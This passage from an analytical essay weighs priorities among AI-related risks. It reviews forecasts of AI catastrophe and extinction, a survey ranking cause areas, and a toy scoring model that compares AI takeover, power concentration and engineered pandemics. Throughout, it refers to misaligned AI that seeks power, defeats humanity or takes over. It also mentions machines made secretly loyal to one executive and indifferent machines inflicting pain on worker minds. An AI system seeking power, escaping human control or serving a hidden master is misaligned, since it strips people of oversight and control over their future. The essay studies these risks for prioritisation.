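For a total utilitarian, the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, whether humans or machines enjoy it. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* concludes that alignment work may have roughly neutral value on this view. It argues that complex minds probably tend to be conscious whether or not they obey people, and that systems trained on human writing would pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. It adds that few humans are utilitarians, and that if people kept control, they would probably spend most of their wealth on their own comfort.

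This argument is weaker if valorium exists, meaning a use of resources that is far more valuable than any other. If people who keep control devote 1% of resources to a use that is a thousand times better than the rest, that 1% produces about ten times as much value as the other 99%. The comparison with machines then depends on whether any machines would deliberately aim for the best use. The essay's conclusion also applies only under total utilitarianism. According to the essay, alignment is still clearly valuable to anyone who cares especially about the human species or about people alive today.

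If value has a low ceiling, there is a much stronger reason to oppose rule by one person. In the example with a million owners, 10% of the universe's resources could be enough to bring the world close to the ceiling, so dividing power would produce nearly all the possible value. With one ruler, there would still be only a 10% chance of this. But the calculation assumes that the other 90% of owners do nothing terrible with their resources.

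That assumption matters most to people who give priority to preventing suffering. If 99 units of resources produce happiness and one unit produces equally intense suffering, someone who weighs them equally will find the result excellent. MacAskill estimates that, given uncertainty about ethics, bad things like suffering should count about four to ten times as much as good things like happiness. Even if suffering counts ten times as much, the total is 99 − 10 = 89. For someone who gives suffering more than 99 times as much weight, the same world is worse than an empty one. That person might prefer a takeover by machines that feel nothing and create nothing that can feel. But a takeover by indifferent machines could also be the worst outcome, if they built vast numbers of workers and made them feel pain as an efficient way to control them.

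If moral truths exist, values are more likely to converge, because people and machines could both discover those truths, though they might still ignore them.

People who don't believe in moral truths can still ask what they would want after long and careful reflection, and MacAskill thinks most of his argument still holds when put in those terms. But without moral truths, there is less reason to expect two people to reach the same conclusions after reflection, let alone a person and a machine. Someone who rejects moral truths may therefore have more reason to care who holds power, because perhaps few others would use it to bring about what that person wants.

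## What estimates and surveys say about priorities

Ranking the consequences of human-level AI requires knowing how likely each one is, how long it would last, and how much value it would create or destroy. Nobody can measure these probabilities because the events have never happened, so researchers have asked experts and forecasters to estimate them. They have sometimes also asked people what they would work on.

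### Early estimates by cause

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within about 100 years. His figures include disasters that some people would survive.

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For five months, 169 people made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular risks. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 remaining. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, compared the superforecasters' median forecasts with Ord's.

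| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| All causes | 16.67% | 1% | 9.05% |

The ranking of causes depends on what counts as a disaster. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They nearly agreed with Ord about nuclear weapons, but their extinction figure for AI was about 26 times lower than his estimate, and their figure for engineered pathogens was 330 times lower.

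The pathogen figures are less reliable than the others. The institute left the question about engineered pandemics out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked it once in a survey afterwards. The forecasters therefore never debated it as they had debated AI.

Neither tournament measure covers an AI takeover that most people survive, although such a takeover could decide the whole long-run future. In the discussion under Hutchinson's post on extinction, MacAskill gave humans a more than 50% chance, and perhaps 80% or more, of still existing after 2100 if AI took over. At 80%, a 10% chance of takeover means a 2% chance of extinction. Different definitions could therefore explain much of the gap between Ord and the superforecasters, but 2% is still about five times the superforecasters' figure. Another commenter, Linch, expected a takeover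 to kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. The tournament would not count the first case even as a catastrophe.

The tournament's AI experts were more worried, with medians of 3% for extinction by AI and 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. All these forecasts allow for the possibility that human-level AI never arrives. In the survey afterwards, the institute asked people to assume that it arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The higher figures are more relevant to ranking the consequences of human-level AI, because the ranking assumes that it arrives.

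### Newer estimates

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a newer panel of experts and superforecasters, and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

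With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. This leaves roughly 5% for all other causes in both scenarios, though medians don't have to add up exactly. So these figures don't suggest that the experts expect rapid progress to make nuclear war or pandemics much less likely.

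However, AI is hard to separate from other causes. Some forecasters thought it was becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. If a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, people working on AI and people working on pandemics could both count the deaths as part of their problem.

The panel also considered much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Such an event could be terrible without affecting the long-run future.

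The panel's closest question on the distribution of power was how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, and the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two more would join them if AI progresses rapidly. This is a serious warning about democracy, but a country that loses its democracy can regain it within a generation. The forecast doesn't give the chance of a dictatorship that lasts thousands of years.

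The panel also expected large benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy and prevent over a million deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. These benefits could matter more to people alive today than a small change in risk, but they matter much less for the long-run future if they would eventually have arrived anyway.

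The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It asked them a broader question, how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. About half the researchers gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

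The same figure came up again in September 2026, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

These four figures of 10% describe different events, so they do not confirm one another. Ord's covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential from AI by 2120. The panel's assumes rapid progress and requires hundreds of millions of deaths by 2100, but allows for a full recovery. The AI researchers' requires a permanent outcome but not deaths, and Hinton's requires everyone to die within ten years. Someone who accepts Hinton's estimate should give a higher figure for the other three events. People who are very unsure may also choose 10% because it is a round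 number that sounds serious without sounding certain.

Christiano's view has become more urgent since 2014, when he expected the effects of human-level AI to be gradual. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning is clear, but "meaningful" could mean 2% to one reader and 40% to another.

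### How weak the numbers are

Small changes in a question can shift the median answer by decades. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. For machines that can do every occupation, the median was 2098. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks, but they are 56 years apart. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), similar questions in the 2023 survey produced a gap of more than 69 years.

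The researchers' answers about extinction were more consistent. The survey asked that question in three versions, and the mean across all three was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version alone. This is some evidence that the wording didn't produce the result, though the estimate could still be inaccurate.

Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received replies from 10% of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered nearly the same question as the researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public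 Event* (2026). Slightly different wording and AI's improvement in the two years between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to attend an event about it.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, so it is hard to tell which forecasters deserve more trust. The tournament therefore rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The 20% of superforecasters who did this best gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI. This would favour low estimates if people who predict their colleagues well also predict the world well. But superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may simply know each other's opinions.

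Both groups underestimated progress in AI, however, and superforecasters did so by more. According to the article *Forecasting Research Institute* in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work with machine-written summaries, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, while experts had given 24.6%. The superforecasters could still be right about extinction, since they thought it unlikely even if human-level AI arrived.

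Someone who can't decide whom to trust shouldn't simply choose the lower figure. Giving equal weight to the tournament's AI experts (3%) and superforecasters (0.38%) gives 1.69%, more than half the experts' figure. Likewise, someone who trusts every respondent in the survey of AI researchers equally should use the mean, 18.3%. The mean is nearly twice the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

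### A survey about what to work on

In February 2026 MacAskill surveyed people at a meeting on existential security, and he later described the results in reply to Hutchinson. He asked them to imagine assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and to rank nine areas. The combined order was:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned AI that seeks power
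3. AI's effect on reasoning, coordination and decisions, tied with governance after human-level AI
5. Biological risks
6. AI character
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices)
9. Space governance

MacAskill warned that only 16 people had answered and that they were probably not typical even of those at the meeting. The people who came also already took existential risks seriously. An economist who expects AI to be an ordinary technology, or someone whose top priority is malaria, would be unlikely to attend.

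The combined order also doesn't show how the 16 people voted. MacAskill used Borda scores, which give an area one point for every area ranked below it, so with nine areas a first place earns eight points. In an invented example, nine people put misaligned AI first and power concentration second, and the other seven put power concentration first and misaligned AI fourth. Misaligned AI scores 9 × 8 + 7 × 5 = 107 and power concentration scores 9 × 7 + 7 × 8 = 119, so power concentration comes first although most people ranked misaligned AI above it. A survey this small could easily produce such a result.

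The survey asked which problem one more person should work on, so even if its results were accurate, they would not show which danger respondents thought was larger. MacAskill thinks people in his own community devote between 10 and 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to extreme power concentration, after adjusting for quality. He sees the growing interest in power concentration partly as a correction to this imbalance. Someone could agree with him and still think AI takeover is the greater danger.

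His estimates for events by 2100 also support a broad set of priorities. He puts the chance of an event that permanently stops Earth-originating life from reaching the stars at under 1%, and the chance of one that alters civilisation's long-term value at over 50%. A commenter called Jari asked whether the lower figure allowed for mirror life, organisms that are built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life and might escape natural defences. Jari added that new technologies could make destroying the world much easier over the next 75 years.

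If such dangers raised the chance of permanent extinction from 1% to 5%, events that alter the value of civilisation would have to change it by 10% on average, rather than 2%, to matter as much. A 10% change is still fairly small, so Hutchinson's doubts about lasting and predictable effects threaten MacAskill's conclusion more than a moderate error in his extinction estimate would.

### From importance to priority

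How much good one more person can do also depends on neglectedness and tractability, and on whether people know which outcome to aim for.

Crowding can have a large effect. Assume again that an extra worker's value falls in proportion to the number already there, and that AI takeover and power concentration are equally tractable. If 10 times as many people work on AI takeover, an extra person does more good on power concentration as long as solving it would be worth more than a tenth as much as solving AI takeover. With 100 times as many people, it would only need to be worth more than a hundredth as much.

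The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also distinguished the size of a risk from where extra resources should go. According to Hadshar, they were asked to divide an extra $10,000 among several risks, then the time of 100 new researchers, and finally $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on catastrophic risks. AI received the largest share in every case except when superforecasters divided the $50 billion after the tournament, when they gave the most to nuclear risk. They may have thought AI was less important overall but more neglected. People with low estimates of AI risk can therefore still think it should get the largest share of extra resources.

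Work may also be neglected because it rarely succeeds. Jordan Arel, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, argued that so few people have tried to improve humanity's long-term path that it is hard to say how tractable the work is. That uncertainty is a good reason to pay a few people to find out, but a weaker reason to move hundreds of people from AI safety, which already has methods they could use.

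A success can also be worth less if the same change would probably have happened later without it. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, estimated that even a permanent European ban on battery cages for hens would end their use only three to ten years sooner.

In a 2023 essay for Cold Takes, Karnofsky put misaligned AI first and power imbalances second, mainly because he was clearer about which outcomes to aim for in these areas. He was confident that it would be bad for AI systems to defeat humanity and pursue their own goals, and good for good decision-makers to make the most important decisions. He wanted more thought about the early uses of AI, the rights of digital minds and policies that might last, but doubted that anyone could yet choose a goal in these areas that would still look right later. The newsletter Future Matters summarised his reason as uncertainty about whether such work would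 help or harm.

A simple formula shows how much this uncertainty costs. Suppose a policy would do as much good if it is right as harm if it is wrong, and let p be the probability that it is right. Then

expected benefit = (2p − 1) × benefit if right

If p is 95%, the policy keeps 90% of its potential benefit, but if p is 60%, it keeps only 20%. The less certain policy would have to be four and a half times as important to be equally valuable. A study that raises p from 60% to 75% raises the expected benefit from 20% to 50% of the potential. An unclear goal is therefore a reason to delay campaigning and can be a strong reason to study the problem.

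Karnofsky ranked power imbalances below misaligned AI partly because he found it hard to say who the good decision-makers are. Rival companies each claim to be helping the world by building powerful AI first. He feared that people would overrate leaders who resemble themselves. He also feared that efforts to help the United States win could make developers less careful and encourage other governments to start their own projects.

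These objections to choosing a winner are strong, but they apply much less to preventing coups. People who disagree about which company should lead can agree that no chief executive should have an army of secretly loyal machines. Respondents to MacAskill's survey ranked AI-enabled concentration of power, not victory for a particular country, so the two rankings may conflict less than they seem to.

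### A comparison with invented numbers

Putting these factors together shows how easily a ranking can change. Let

score = chance of the outcome × share of future value lost × share of the risk that one unit of work removes

A unit of work could be, for example, $1 million spent well. Crowding and tractability both affect how much of the risk it removes.

| Problem | Chance | Value lost | Risk removed by one unit | Score, in millionths |
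|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 9 |
| Power concentration | 10% | 40% | 3 in 10,000 | 12 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 100% | 10 in 10,000 | 10 |

Power concentration ranks first because work on it removes three times as large a share of the risk as work on AI takeover does, although power concentration would destroy less than half as much value. Its score of 12 in the table assumes that its effects last. If there is only an even chance that they last, and they do almost no long-run damage otherwise, the score falls to 6 and power concentration ranks last. It stays ahead of AI takeover only if the chance of lasting is above 75%. People who agree on all the other numbers could therefore still rank these problems differently, depending on whether they accept the arguments about copying goals exactly and replacing human officials.

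Published estimates can move the scores much further. AI takeover scores about 16 if its probability is 18.3%, the AI researchers' mean for extinction or disempowerment, but only 0.3 if it is 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure for extinction. Engineered pandemics score 33 with Ord's estimate of 3.3% and 0.1 with the superforecasters' 0.01%. Someone could rank pandemics far above everything else or ignore them, depending on which of these two careful sources they believed. The scores differ partly because the estimates cover different events, but people who compare causes often have nothing better.

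The share of risk that a unit of work removes may be the least certain number. The surveys above estimate the chance of various disasters, but not how much $1 million would reduce it. If the chance and the share removed could each be off by a factor of three, the score could be off by a factor of nine. A lead of 12 to 9 is then no reason for someone who is good at the lower-scoring kind of work to switch to the other.

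The scores would also change as people acted on them. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the number of people already doing it, power concentration's score falls from 12 to 9 once its workforce has grown by a third, and AI takeover becomes an equally good choice for the next person. Few people work on power concentration, so a small number of newcomers could be enough to cause this.
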